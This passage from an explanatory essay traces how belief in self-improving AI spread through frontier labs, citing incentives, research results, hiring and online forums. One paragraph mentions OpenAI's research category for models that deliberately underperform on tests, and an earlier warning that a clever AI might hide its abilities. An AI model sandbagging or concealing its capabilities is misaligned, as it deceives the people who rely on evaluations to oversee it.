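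Commercial incentives explain the goal of automating research well, and Pachocki's own reason is close to this. They are also consistent with Anthropic weakening its promise to pause because of what competitors might do. They explain less well why Anthropic made the promise at all, or why OpenAI has a rule that it must halt if its research programme succeeds too well. The frameworks may have helped the companies shape regulation, since GovAI notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would probably have picked dangers the public had heard of.

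Another possibility is that the results would have convinced anyone. Pachocki describes spending a night at the office with a colleague in mid-2023, after an experiment persuaded them that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. Anthropic also had a striking result in April 2026, when it gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000. However, people chose the problem, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

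Results like these can explain why belief in the loop grew, but they came too late to explain how it started. When Google DeepMind first listed AI research among its dangers in May 2024, AI wrote less than 5 percent of Anthropic's code. Altman had been writing about self-improving software nine years earlier.

China offers a rough comparison, because its companies also build strong models. Participants who knew China's research community told Field and colleagues that people there widely doubted an intelligence explosion. A Chinese professor said the companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. If results alone were enough to persuade people, Chinese researchers should be reaching the same conclusion, perhaps with some delay. But this evidence is a few people's impressions from 2025, and no one has done similar interviews inside Chinese companies.

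The labs may also have hired people who already agreed. Some of the interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier labs. If so, conversations at work may have changed few minds. But the forums helped to produce these believers, and people like Nanda, who read LessWrong years before he joined Anthropic, brought the argument with them when they were hired. Not everyone arrives convinced. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak days before starting at OpenAI that people still had to choose what the AI should improve and check whether it had worked.

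The basic idea is also older than the forums. Good published it in 1965, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades. In his essay, Pachocki credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in the 1990s that machines would overtake people, and does not mention Yudkowsky. The forums' influence is easier to see in the details of the rules. For instance, OpenAI's framework has a research category for models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could, and Yudkowsky had warned Christiano in 2021 that a clever AI might hide its abilities. Researchers could have thought of this without him, but so many of them had read the same websites that it would be surprising if they had all arrived at the same list of fears independently.

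The companies could learn more by asking employees in their first week what they expect from self-improving AI, and asking again two years later. If the answers hardly changed, the culture would come mostly from hiring. If sceptics became believers, the companies could then ask whether they had changed their minds because of their colleagues or because of the models.
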